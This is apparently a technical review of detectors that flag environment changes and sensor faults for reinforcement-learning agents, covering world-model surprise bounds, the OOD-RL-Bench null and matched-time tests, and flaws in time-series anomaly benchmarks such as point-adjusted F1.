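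However, the tables give detection times without the false alarm rates the detectors actually reached, and a threshold based on a limited number of episodes can miss a 1% target by a wide margin. The shared rule may also suit one detector better than the other. PEDM's scores can contain occasional large errors, which a running total carries into later steps, whereas DEXTER's overlapping windows already smooth its scores.

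Running both detectors would be a sensible response to the reversal. If each were allowed false alarms in 0.5% of episodes, the combined rate would be at most 1%. By the formula from the worked example, halving a detector's false-alarm allowance means it needs an extra ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence, which is less than the correlated noise provides in one step. The added delay would be longer for subtle changes, but one detector could still catch changes that the other misses.

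### Later results on the same detectors

Aljaafari and colleagues reran the correlated-noise tests in CartPole and Reacher with DEEDEE, which replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics with two: the average of the ten-step window and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the rest. DEEDEE's AUROC averaged about 0.05 higher than DEXTER's when the noise affected observations and about 0.09 higher when it affected the state. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

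They find it notable that two statistics that don't measure timing can together detect a change in it. The effect of correlation on averages explains much of this. Independent noise values tend to cancel out, so an average of ten varies only 0.32 times as much as a single value. With φ = 0.95 and constant strength, neighbouring values cancel very little, and the average varies 0.92 times as much. Extreme window averages therefore become common after onset. The average alone gave an AUROC of at least 0.80 in all six CartPole settings with noisy observations.

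The reversal persisted on the severe disturbances in Reacher, where PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four of five and DEEDEE between 0.65 and 0.72. This isn't an independent confirmation, because nearly all of PEDM's and DEXTER's Reacher scores match those from 2024 to two decimal places, and the two papers share an author. Aljaafari and colleagues also tuned one of DEEDEE's settings on 100 extra episodes. If those episodes contained the same disturbances as the test, DEEDEE had an advantage over the other detectors.

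Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) found a different reversal in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They either set physical properties such as gravity and mass to random values or randomly perturbed the agent's actions. Their detector, COTD, uses an ensemble of networks to reconstruct each new state from the previous one, and scores the error. The table gives AUROC.

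| Task | Physics changed: PEDM | DEXTER | COTD | Actions perturbed: PEDM | DEXTER | COTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Ant | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Pendulum | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| CartPole | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

In all four tasks, PEDM beat DEXTER on altered physics but lost to it on perturbed actions. In the 2024 tests, however, PEDM had won easily on severe action noise, so the kind of disturbance alone doesn't determine which detector wins. The size of the disturbance and the way researchers score the episodes can matter as much.

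Prashant and colleagues report that COTD is best overall, but DEXTER beat it on perturbed actions in three of the four tasks. COTD's overall score also includes a category they added, unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment, on which they didn't score PEDM or DEXTER. Including that category raises COTD's LunarLander score from 0.76 to 0.81. They also say COTD guarantees a chosen rate of true detections, but it sets its threshold using only data from the unchanged environment. That can control false alarms but can't guarantee the detection rate, which depends on the change.

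Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew went further in keeping their choice of disturbances independent of the results. Before running any detector, they measured how much each disturbance altered the readings or actions, and used that to set five levels of severity. Only four kinds of disturbance met their conditions in all six tasks: noisy readings, readings that dropped to zero, an abrupt shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator. They compared each changed run with an unchanged one at the same time step.

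On this test, PEDM averaged an AUROC of 0.917 and DEXTER 0.905. DEXTER was ahead in LunarLander and in a simplified version of the Atari game *Breakout*, and PEDM was ahead in the other four tasks. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the earlier benchmark from Mittag and colleagues, PEDM had led on altered dynamics in LunarLander. At the lowest severity, PEDM scored 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780, so DEXTER's 2024 advantage on minor disturbances didn't carry over to these changes.

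PEDM detected changes an average of 12.5 steps after onset and DEXTER 46.4 steps after, with false alarms on about 5% of unchanged steps for both. A detector that raised alarms independently at random on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps on average. DEXTER can be slower than that despite its high AUROC because its overlapping windows probably make its alarms cluster, with long gaps between clusters. DEXTER+C took 131.8 steps, but its threshold had to meet a stricter target of false alarms in 5% of episodes, not 5% of steps.

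Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew's own detector, ACTI, came first with 0.958. It compares how well a forward model predicts the next state with how well a backward model reconstructs the previous one. Unusually, they also tested a version without the backward model, keeping everything else the same. This simpler version had an equally good AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so they recommend it instead.

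They attribute the good results partly to averaging the scores over 20 steps, which added 0.040 to ACTI's AUROC at the middle level of severity. ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which scores one step at a time, was 0.041. Giving PEDM the same averaging would show how much of that lead comes from ACTI's model and how much from the averaging, which any detector could use.

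## World-model agents: detection delay, false alarms and what counts as new

Most detectors in the control-task benchmarks are separate programs that researchers train alongside the agent. Some agents already contain much of what a detector needs, because they learn a world model for training or planning. Zollicoffer and colleagues turned such a model into a change detector for agents that take images as input. Their results show how much a published detection delay depends on the false alarm rate and on the step at which researchers start counting.

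### A world model with and without its memory

Most of their tests use DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on episodes the model generates. Three parts of the model matter for detection. The first keeps a memory, h, which summarises earlier observations and actions. The second combines h with the current image, x, into a compact code, z, of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The third predicts z from h before x arrives. Training pulls this prediction towards z, so in a familiar environment h nearly determines what the agent will see next.

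A novelty makes the memory a worse guide to the present image. The detector's anomaly score is therefore the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution over z with the image and its distribution without it. Zollicoffer and colleagues compare this score with a limit that they recalculate at every step:

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]

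The symbol h₀ stands for a blank memory, a vector of zeros. Each of the three terms measures how far a distribution based on less information is from p(z|h,x), which uses both the memory and the image. The distribution in the left-hand term uses only the memory. On the right, the distribution in the first term uses neither, and the one in the second term uses only the image. The detector raises an alarm when the inequality fails.

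The right side simplifies to the average of ln[p(z|h₀,x) / p(z|h₀)], the information that the image adds when the memory is blank. The left side is the information it adds when the memory is intact. The inequality therefore holds only if the image adds no more information with the memory intact than with it blank.

Suppose z records only whether a door is open, and the image and memory together leave no doubt. With a blank memory, the model gives "open" and "shut" 50% each, and adding the image raises the probability of the correct answer to 95%. The right side is ln(0.95/0.5), or 0.64. Now suppose the agent has just turned the right key, so with its memory the model is 99% sure that the door will open. If the door opens, the left side is 0.01, which is below 0.64, and there is no alarm. If the door stays shut, the left side is 4.6 and the detector raises an alarm.

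The rule works less well when the environment is partly random. If the lock normally jams one time in ten, a well-trained model assigns a jam a probability of 10%. Each jam then makes the left side 2.3, which is still above 0.64, so every ordinary jam causes a false alarm. If the lock starts to jam three times in ten, alarms become three times as frequent, but the rule cannot detect the increase because it keeps no running total.

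Zollicoffer and colleagues prove the inequality only for an ideal model, one that is correct and for which the image adds no information beyond what is in memory. The proof also requires the image to be informative on its own. They acknowledge that the inequality can fail without any novelty and describe it as an approximation rather than a strict guarantee.

The inequality is only approximate, but it was chosen to avoid tuning a threshold on known changes. It takes its limit from the model instead. The drawback is that an operator cannot adjust it to get earlier warnings in exchange for a few more false alarms.

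### Results in games and simulated robots

The tests cover a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, four Atari games, and four simulated robot tasks. Zollicoffer and colleagues ran the trained agent, without retraining it, for 50,000 steps over many episodes in each altered environment. They compared their rule, the KL bound, with two other detectors. The first combines CUSUM with RIQN, the ensemble of forecasting networks from the control-task benchmarks. The second, PP-MARE, is their own simpler method. It generates one image from the memory alone and another after the real image has arrived, then averages the difference between their pixels. Both need thresholds, which the researchers tuned for each environment.

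Delays in the table are average numbers of steps, counted from the first moment the change could be observed. The KL bound's false alarm rate was at most 1% in all of these environments.

| Environment and change | KL bound: delay | RIQN: delay | KL bound: AUROC | RIQN: AUROC | RIQN: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*: one arm disabled | 52.6 | 347.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 17% |
| *Kangaroo*: agent moved to another floor | 9.9 | 166.3 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 39% |
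| *Seaquest*: gravity grows stronger | 45.8 | 157.3 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 43% |
| Cartpole: slightly noisy observations | 24.1 | 3.7 | 0.85 | ≥ 0.99 | 68% |
| Cartpole: heavier pole (small change) | 51.9 | 6.2 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 68% |
| Cartpole: more damping (large change) | 25.0 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 68% |

The KL bound was also about 500 times faster to compute than RIQN in the Atari games and about 1,300 times faster in the robot tasks. But when the joints of a running four-legged robot became much stiffer, the bound's AUROC was 0.51, about the same as chance, and its delay was 112.9 steps. RIQN did no better.

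AUROC here measures only the left side of the inequality, but the alarm depends on both sides. In *Seaquest*, the left side separated changed from unchanged steps very well, with an AUROC of 0.95, yet the alarm was off by 45.8 steps on average. A threshold on the left side alone might have been faster, which suggests that doing without one made detection slower.

### When a short delay means little

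In *Boxing*, the KL bound was clearly better than RIQN, with a shorter delay and fewer false alarms. The Cartpole results don't show which is better. With the heavier pole, RIQN raised an alarm after 6.2 steps, compared with 51.9 for the KL bound, but had a false alarm rate of 68%.

A 68% false-alarm rate is much worse if it counts steps than if it counts episodes, and Zollicoffer and colleagues don't say which they counted. A detector that raised alarms on a random 68% of steps would flag any change after about half a step on average, so a delay of 6.2 steps would be unimpressive. But if 68% is the share of 500-step episodes with a false alarm, a detector with a constant chance of error at each step would run for about 440 steps between false alarms, and a delay of 6.2 steps would be excellent.

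The damping result supports the first reading. RIQN reacted in 1.7 steps, but its AUROC was 0.52, so its scores hardly differed from those in the unchanged environment. It would almost certainly have raised these alarms without the change. With the heavier pole, its AUROC was higher than the KL bound's, so its scores did contain evidence of the change. A higher threshold might have removed most of the false alarms and kept some of the speed, but we can't tell from the published delay.

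The *Boxing* figures are harder to explain if the rate counts steps, because random alarms on 17% of steps would give an average delay of about five steps, not 347.5. RIQN's alarms may have come in clusters. Zollicoffer and colleagues also define the delay as the number of steps the alarm is "off", so the average may include alarms that came too early.

PP-MARE has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its delay in *Boxing* was 22.5 steps, compared with 52.6 for the KL bound. But its false alarm rate was 4%, and random alarms on 4% of steps would take about 24 steps to produce the first alarm after the change. The KL bound's delay is more impressive, because random alarms on 1% of steps would take about 99.

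*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* makes such a comparison fair by adjusting every detector's threshold until all of them go equally long between false alarms on unchanged text, before comparing delays. A detector that raises an alarm too early or not at all receives the maximum possible delay, so it can't improve its score by raising alarms at random. The KL bound has no threshold to adjust, but the researchers could have raised RIQN's threshold until the two false alarm rates matched.

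### Finding the first observable moment

Experimenters have to decide when each change first becomes observable. For some changes, Zollicoffer and colleagues tied this moment to what the agent does or sees. In *Boxing*, it was the agent's first attempt to use the disabled arm. When they added lava to the grid world, it was the step at which the lava came into view. For most changes in the games and robot tasks, they used a fixed step, such as step 100 in *Freeway*.

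Counting the delay from the agent's first attempt to use the disabled arm avoids penalizing the detector if the agent leaves the arm unused for 300 steps. But an operator still has to wait through those 300 steps, and the published delay doesn't include them.

Counting delay from a fixed step works only if the change is visible at once. Cars vanishing from a road are, but gravity in *Seaquest* grows stronger gradually from step 300, so the KL bound's delay of 45.8 steps may include a period when the change was barely visible. Damping affects a joint only when it moves, so a pole that the agent holds almost still shows little effect. In these cases the count starts at onset, and part of the delay may come from the environment rather than the detector.

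Detection delay is also harder to measure when objects go missing. When the monkeys disappear from *Kangaroo*, the delay is counted from when they are "fully on the screen". The change is obvious if they vanish at that moment, but if they never appear, someone has to work out from the normal game when they would have.

Another difficulty is that changes to a robot's body or to friction were present from step 1. The world model has almost no history at the start of an episode, so its anomaly score tends to be high for the first few steps even when nothing has changed. A detector that raised an alarm on the first step of every 500-step episode would detect these changes with no delay, yet have a false alarm rate of only 0.2% of steps. The KL bound doesn't seem to have benefited from these early high scores. In the walking task, it detected a longer thigh immediately but took 17.3 steps to detect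 slightly higher friction. If it had always raised an alarm at the start, both delays would have been close to zero.

Some changes may never become observable. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, notes that an agent must experience a change in NovGrid to become aware of it. In one experiment, lava became harmless, which opened a shorter route to the goal, but a DreamerV2 agent never found it. Balloch and colleagues call this kind of change a shortcut novelty. Harmless lava doesn't get in the agent's way as a broken lock does. If the agent never steps on the lava, there is no first observable moment from which to measure a delay, so an average delay can't include the episode, however long the change lasts.

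### The back of the door

A world model learns only from what the agent sees, and an agent with a good policy sees less of its environment. In the MiniGrid task, the agent starts on the left, unlocks the door and walks to a goal on the right. It soon learns not to turn round, so the world model is trained on few or no views of the door's other side.

Zollicoffer and colleagues write that if the agent instead starts on the right and sees the back of the door, the KL bound flags this view as novel. When they trained an agent from both sides of the map, the detector no longer flagged the back of the door, and its accuracy improved.

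The first result was not clearly an error. The door had always had a back, so a definition that compares two environments would not count the back as new. Boult and colleagues define novelty relative to experience so far, so under their definition it could count. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the alarm technically correct, since the agent had failed to learn about this part of its environment, but say such alarms are not always what the designer intends.

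The purpose of the alarm seems to me a better guide than the definition.

The alarm is useful to an operator who wants the agent to stop whenever its training no longer covers the situation, because the policy is as untested there as the world model, but an operator who uses alarms to decide when a lock needs repair would inspect a door that works. The score can be high either because a confident prediction failed or because the model never learned to predict the scene. Distinguishing these cases would require some record of what the agent has already seen.

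Training from both sides worked because the researchers knew which view was missing. They acknowledge that an agent can't prepare this way for changes nobody anticipates.

Other work aims only to flag unfamiliar views. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) trained a novelty detector on the same images as a robot's world model. Their planner avoids actions whose predicted results the detector flags as unfamiliar, because the world model's predictions are least reliable for unfamiliar states. In a simulated cloth task, this reduced the average distance from the goal shape from 9.2 to 5.4, though over only five scenes. They list the resulting bias against unseen states as a limitation. Such a planner would tend to avoid the back of the door, and so never learn that it is harmless.

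### What the experimenters knew

Zollicoffer and colleagues also discuss a problem with their own position. Researchers who test a detector create the changes themselves, so they know what is coming, but the method must not benefit from that knowledge. Zollicoffer and colleagues reply that they developed both the KL bound and PP-MARE before choosing the Atari games and robot tasks.

The reply is fairly convincing for the KL bound, because a rule without a threshold leaves little to adjust. Zollicoffer and colleagues also explain in their summary that the changes drew on existing toolkits, including HackAtari and the RealWorldRL Suite. But the reply doesn't cover MiniGrid, the only environment in an earlier version of the paper, or the choice of which altered games to include. Keeping the novelties hidden from the developers until testing, as in the SAIL-ON trials, would have removed both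 doubts.

The rivals could also have benefited from knowledge of the changes, since their results come from their best tuned settings. However, RIQN's tuned setting had a false alarm rate of 68%, which few operators would choose, so the tuning may not have found RIQN's most useful setting.

Applying the method to other world models required more judgement. The transformer-based IRIS has no single memory vector to blank out, so the researchers had to find a substitute for each term of the inequality. In *Freeway*, this version took 2.8 to 13.4 steps to detect changes that the DreamerV2 version detected at once. The diffusion-based Diamond generates the next image directly and has no code z, so the KL bound can't be calculated, and the researchers used PP-MARE instead. It detected all three changes almost immediately, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. However, PP-MARE is a pixel comparison with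 a threshold, so this result is not evidence for the inequality.

### Later work with world models

In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, however, Yang (2026) found one-step surprise too weak and noisy to trigger detection reliably in DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. Yang's agent reads body measurements instead of images and keeps learning as it runs, which may partly explain the difference. The detector applies CUSUM to the model's training loss for the same divergence and compares each value with roughly the previous 100, so that slow improvement doesn't hide a sudden rise.

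In three runs of a walking task, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no false alarms before the change. That is quick for a detector that takes one reading every 100 frames, but three runs are too few to tell us much about the false alarm rate. If each run had 40,000 frames before the change, as in Yang's other tests, and the detector spent the first 6,000 warming up, false alarms could have occurred in about 100,000 frames in total. A detector that averaged one false alarm every 34,000 frames would still have none over that span about 5% of the time. Yang leaves calibrating the detector to a target false alarm rate for future work.

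An unnecessary alarm could hurt the agent's performance here, because the agent responds by discarding most of its old training data. Discarding data helped when gravity doubled. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that did so levelled off at a reward of about 716, while one that kept its data recovered to about 900.

Averaging can also hide a change. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) use DreamerV3 to predict 15 steps ahead and average the error over all the agent's readings. They count it as a change when this error is more than three standard deviations from its running average, or when the error in predicted reward is unusual. When they put socks on the rear wheels of a model car, it slipped in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error hardly changed.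 The error for one reading, the car's angular velocity, rose sharply, but averaging it with the other errors diluted the increase.

Gradual changes can also go undetected. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added slowly growing errors to the velocity readings of four simulated robots and monitored a simple one-step predictor. Over a narrow range of drift speeds, the drift went from being almost never detected to almost always detected. At one speed, a one-legged robot fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had raised an alarm. However, this robot also fell in about half of all episodes with almost no drift.

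Hong also found that no detector caught errors that swing back and forth, and concluded that the prediction error contains no trace of them. Part of the contrast with steady drift comes from scale, since at an intensity of 0.01 the drift reaches 7 by the end of the episode, while the swinging error never exceeds 0.01. The failure at the highest intensity, where the swing reaches 0.5, is better evidence that the detectors miss this kind of error. The likelier reason is that the predictor starts each forecast from a reading that is already wrong, so only the small difference between one step and the next can show up. RIQN's one-step forecasts had the same weakness with slow sensor drift. Hong instead argues that positive and negative deviations cancel out, but squared errors can't cancel, and one of the detectors did no averaging.

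Hong's results for the walking robot Walker2d show again how false alarms distort comparisons. With almost no drift, the detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes, depending on their settings. The settings also seemed to differ in how slow a drift they could detect, but these differences almost disappeared once Hong corrected for the false alarms. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) adds another useful check by comparing measured delays with theoretical predictions.

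*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses the surprise measure to decide which sensors an agent should ignore. When a sensor's input is abnormally surprising, the agent looks for a combination of sensors that produces less surprise and acts on that. In a driving simulator, this helped the agent keep earning high rewards as sensors failed, as long as at least one still worked. The method assumes that the sensors are at fault. If the road had changed, the sensors that showed it correctly would be the surprising ones, and the agent might ignore them. The tests used only sensor faults, such as glare and blocked views, so they can't show how often this would happen.

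## OOD-RL-Bench: checking scores against an unchanged run

A detector's anomaly score can rise over an episode even when the environment stays the same. If the environment always changes partway through, the steps after the change score higher partly because they come later, and this inflates the detector's AUROC. OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, measures this effect by running every detector on episodes in which the environment doesn't change.

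The benchmark's first results come from LunarLander, a simple simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. At each step the agent fires one of three engines or none. It receives eight numbers giving the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg is touching the ground. Mittag and colleagues trained one agent until it landed reliably and then left it unaltered. They fitted eight detectors to 30 unchanged episodes and tested them on nine disturbances, with 20 episodes for each. An episode has up to 500 steps, and the disturbance always begins at step 166 and lasts until the episode ends.

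One of the eight detectors is PEDM, the ensemble that forecasts the next state from the current state and action. The time-series features detector resembles DEXTER and summarizes a short window of readings with statistics such as average, slope and range. Two others, a density estimate and the Mahalanobis distance, measure how unusual the current readings are compared with those from unchanged episodes. An autoencoder measures how badly it reconstructs its input, an ensemble measures how much its members' predictions differ, and a CUSUM detector adds up the deviations of a single quantity. The Lyapunov detector, which comes from the study of chaotic systems, finds the stretch of unchanged flight most similar to the current one and measures how quickly the two diverge.

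### Faults in a recording and faults in flight

Five of the disturbances affect only the readings, and Mittag and colleagues add them to recordings of normal flights. They apply the other four, which affect an engine or the physics, while the agent is flying.

Editing a recording doesn't work for an engine fault. If a researcher rewrote the recording so that the main engine fired at every step, the lander would still sink as if the engine were off. A detector could catch that contradiction, but no real fault would produce it. In a live run with the main engine stuck on, the lander climbs, the agent tries to correct its course, and the lander ends up somewhere the agent has never been.

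A sensor fault can be added after the flight because it does not change the physics. The normal and disturbed versions then differ only in the fault, so no detector can raise its score by detecting that the agent has started to fly erratically.

But the recording also leaves out the agent's reaction, because the agent flew with correct readings and only the detector receives the faulty ones. This is realistic for a fault in the link between a spacecraft and its monitor, but not for a broken sensor that the agent steers by. One of the disturbances replaces each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. An agent that relied on such old readings would probably overcorrect and start to swing, which might be much easier to detect than the delay itself.

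### An episode in which nothing changes

For the null test, Mittag and colleagues take unchanged episodes, label every step from 166 onwards as changed, and calculate AUROC as usual. A detector whose scores don't depend on time should get about 0.5.

The Lyapunov detector scored 0.812 on the null test. Its average AUROC on the real disturbances was 0.901, so more than three quarters of its margin over chance appeared even without a disturbance. PEDM and four other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the null test. The density estimate scored 0.376, meaning its scores usually fall later in the flight, so the ordinary AUROC likely understates its performance. These drifts aren't surprising, because the lander starts in the air and ends on the ground, so conditions differ late in an episode even when everything works.

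In the extreme case, a detector that ignores its observations and returns the step number has an ordinary AUROC of 1, because every changed step comes after every unchanged one. Moving the onset to a random step wouldn't help as long as researchers calculate AUROC within each episode, because the changed steps would still come last.

One possible correction is to subtract the null result:

adjusted AUROC = ordinary AUROC − null AUROC + 0.5

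The step-number detector then gets 0.5, as it should. But the correction lowers the scores of working detectors too much. A detector with a null AUROC of 0.68 that separated changed and unchanged steps perfectly would get an adjusted score of only 0.82. Mittag and colleagues recommend the adjusted score as a warning sign and use a different comparison for their rankings.

### Comparing the same part of two flights

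The matched-time comparison pairs each disturbed episode with an unchanged one that has the same random seed. Mittag and colleagues discard the first 166 steps of both and calculate AUROC by comparing scores from the disturbed episodes with scores from the same part of the flight in the unchanged ones. The step-number detector gets exactly 0.5 because its scores are identical in both episodes.

The table gives each detector's average over the nine disturbances. Delay is the number of steps from the onset of a disturbance to the alarm, and an episode without an alarm counts as 334. When checked against an unchanged run, the Lyapunov detector's average score fell from 0.901 to 0.539, which is close to chance. PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, so most of its success came from detecting the disturbances.

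| Detector | Null AUROC | Matched-time AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.68 | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.64 | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | 0.38 | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.67 | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.46 | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov | 0.81 | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.64 | 0.495 | 145.5 |

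CUSUM may have come last because it compares one quantity with a single average. If that quantity normally rises and falls during a flight, CUSUM's running total will grow during some ordinary phases.

The matched-time comparison prevents drift in a detector's scores from inflating its AUROC, but it can also hide a real effect. It pools all 334 steps, so it compares a disturbed step 200 with an unchanged step 450 as well as with an unchanged step 200. Suppose a detector's normal scores rise steadily from 0 to 10 over this period, and a disturbance adds 1 to each of them. Every disturbed step then scores higher than the unchanged step with the same number, but the pooled AUROC is only about 0.60. Comparing only steps with the same number would avoid this.

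With live faults, the two flights can also be at different stages at the same step. If an engine is stuck, for example, the lander may still be in the air when its partner has landed. The density estimate did best on this fault, with an AUROC of 0.919, because the lander soon reached unusual states. Mittag and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the detector can recognise a faulty engine. Their software records both the action the agent commanded and the one the engine carried out. A detector that compared the two would often detect the fault directly, but none of the eight detectors receives the action that was carried out.

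### A good ranking and a late alarm

PEDM has the best AUROC and the worst average delay. When Mittag and colleagues made all of the lander's movements larger, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 but took 297.3 steps on average to raise an alarm. The time-series features detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 26.9 steps.

Most of this difference comes from the thresholds. PEDM's threshold is the highest score on held-out unchanged data instead of a high percentile, so a single odd moment in that data, perhaps a hard landing, can raise the threshold above nearly every score that a disturbance produces. This doesn't affect AUROC, which uses no threshold.

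A fair comparison of delays would need equal false alarm rates. The benchmark's software calculates how often each detector raises an alarm on unchanged flights, but the paper doesn't tabulate the results. We can roughly estimate the rates for two detectors from the hardest disturbance, which enlarges the lander's movements only at steps where the agent fires the main engine. Neither CUSUM nor the time-series features detector could distinguish it from normal flight, with AUROCs of 0.470 and 0.489. If all their alarms there were unrelated to the disturbance, the average delays imply about one false alarm per 170 steps for CUSUM and one per 400 for the time-series features detector. PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes.

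CUSUM was the fastest detector on this disturbance, at 145.9 steps, but its alarms were apparently not caused by the disturbance. By the same estimate, the time-series features detector's false alarms are too rare to explain its delay of 26.9 steps when all movements grew larger, so it was probably responding to that change.

The benchmark also reports the percentage of unchanged steps that would raise an alarm if each detector's threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the disturbed steps. PEDM averaged 37.8% and the time-series features detector 38.4%, so they perform about equally by this measure. But an operator would need examples of the disturbance to set a threshold this way. An operator also doesn't need 95% of the disturbed steps to raise an alarm, since one early alarm is enough.

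PEDM detected changes faster than DEXTER in the same researchers' later six-task comparison, where the two had similar false alarm rates. This supports the view that PEDM was slow in LunarLander because of its threshold, not its model.

### What was easy, what was hard and how much depends on size

For each disturbance, the next table gives the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC.

| Disturbance | How applied | Best detector | AUROC | Its average delay |
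|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all readings | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Recording | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Values of some readings shuffled in time | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted and more variable | Recording | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings arrive late | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
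| Engine command sticks | Live | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movements larger | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements gradually grow larger | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

A lander moves smoothly, so independent noise stands out within a few readings. Late readings are much harder to detect because each one is a normal reading from an earlier moment. PEDM may detect them because the agent's current action doesn't match the old state, but there is no mismatch when the agent has been repeating the same action.

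The poor result on the main engine may come mostly from the labels. All 334 steps after onset count as changed, although the disturbance acts only when the main engine fires. If the engine fired on 30% of steps and the disturbance left the other steps looking normal, even a detector that caught every altered step would get an AUROC of only 0.65. A policy that used the main engine more often would make the same change look easier to detect.

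Mittag and colleagues also tested PEDM on five severities of the disturbance that enlarges all movements. The last column gives the share of unchanged steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were set to catch 95% of disturbed steps.

| Severity | Each movement multiplied by | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56% |
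| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17% |

The 0.927 in the main results was therefore measured on a lander whose every movement had more than doubled in size. With movements 15% larger, this "easy" disturbance was harder to detect than the main-engine disturbance was in the main results. Severity also means something different for each disturbance. For noise, it sets the spread of the errors relative to the normal spread of a reading, and for late readings, it sets how many steps late they arrive. Since a severity of 0.8 isn't equivalent across disturbances, the table can't show which kinds of change are inherently hard to detect.

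### What one lander can't settle

Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of their software. The published ranking comes from one policy in one simulated environment, and they describe both as limitations. Other researchers can add a detector, a disturbance or an environment without rewriting the rest of the benchmark.

PEDM ranks first with an average of 0.874, against 0.839 for the time-series features detector, but its whole lead comes from two of the nine disturbances, the late readings and the main engine. Without them, both detectors average 0.93. On those two, PEDM's better AUROC would have been of little use to an operator, because with its published threshold it hardly ever raised an alarm.

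Twenty episodes are enough to show that the Lyapunov detector's scores drift, since the 95% confidence interval for its null AUROC is 0.76 to 0.87. They are too few for finer distinctions. The density estimate's interval is 0.27 to 0.49, and its results varied widely from flight to flight.

Matched-time comparison doesn't fully correct for the fixed onset, because the delays are still measured only on disturbed flights. As in the smart-home trials, an alarm at a fixed time would score well, and a detector whose scores naturally rise at about step 166 would have an unfair advantage. To catch such a detector, researchers would need to publish the alarm rate at each step of the unchanged flights.

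### The same mistakes in time-series research

Researchers who look for faults in recorded data, such as server or spacecraft readings, ran into similar problems earlier. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that most examples in the field's popular datasets had at least one of four flaws.

Wu and Keogh solved 316 of the 367 series in a dataset from Yahoo with a single line of code, such as a rule that flags any unusually large jump. They searched for the best constants for each series, an advantage that a detector in use wouldn't have. Still, it is hard to claim that a complicated neural network is progress when one line with a few constants does as well.

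Other datasets contained far too many anomalies. In some NASA recordings, a single anomaly took up more than half of the test data. Labels were sometimes wrong. A record of taxi demand in New York marks five anomalies, including Thanksgiving and Christmas. But Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day and large street protests. A detector that correctly flagged those events would have scored poorly.

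The remaining flaw, run-to-failure bias, is much like the drift in LunarLander. Machines often run until they break, so anomalies tend to come near the end of a recording, and a program that always flags the last point is very likely to be right. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, a 2024 survey, suggests that some of this bias may be unavoidable, since systems are more likely to work and then fail than the reverse. Lasting changes always create this bias, because the changed part of an episode always follows the unchanged part. Better datasets can't remove it, so tests for agents need unchanged runs.

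Wu and Keogh advised researchers to abandon the old datasets and released a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, in which each series has exactly one anomaly.

### How point adjustment rewards guessing

Time-series researchers also used a scoring rule that made weak detectors look excellent. They usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are anomalous) with recall (the share of anomalous steps that the detector flags):

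F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Under point adjustment, if the detector flags any step in an anomalous stretch, the evaluator counts every step in that stretch as detected before calculating F1. This seems reasonable at first, because an operator needs only one alarm to start looking for a fault.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, including 100 consecutive anomalous ones. A real detector flags 70 of the anomalous steps and 20 normal ones. A second program flags 2% of all steps at random, so on average it flags 2 anomalous steps and 18 normal ones.

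| | Correct flags | False flags | Plain F1 | Correct flags after adjustment | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 70 | 20 | 0.74 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Random program | 2 | 18 | 0.03 | 100 | 0.92 |

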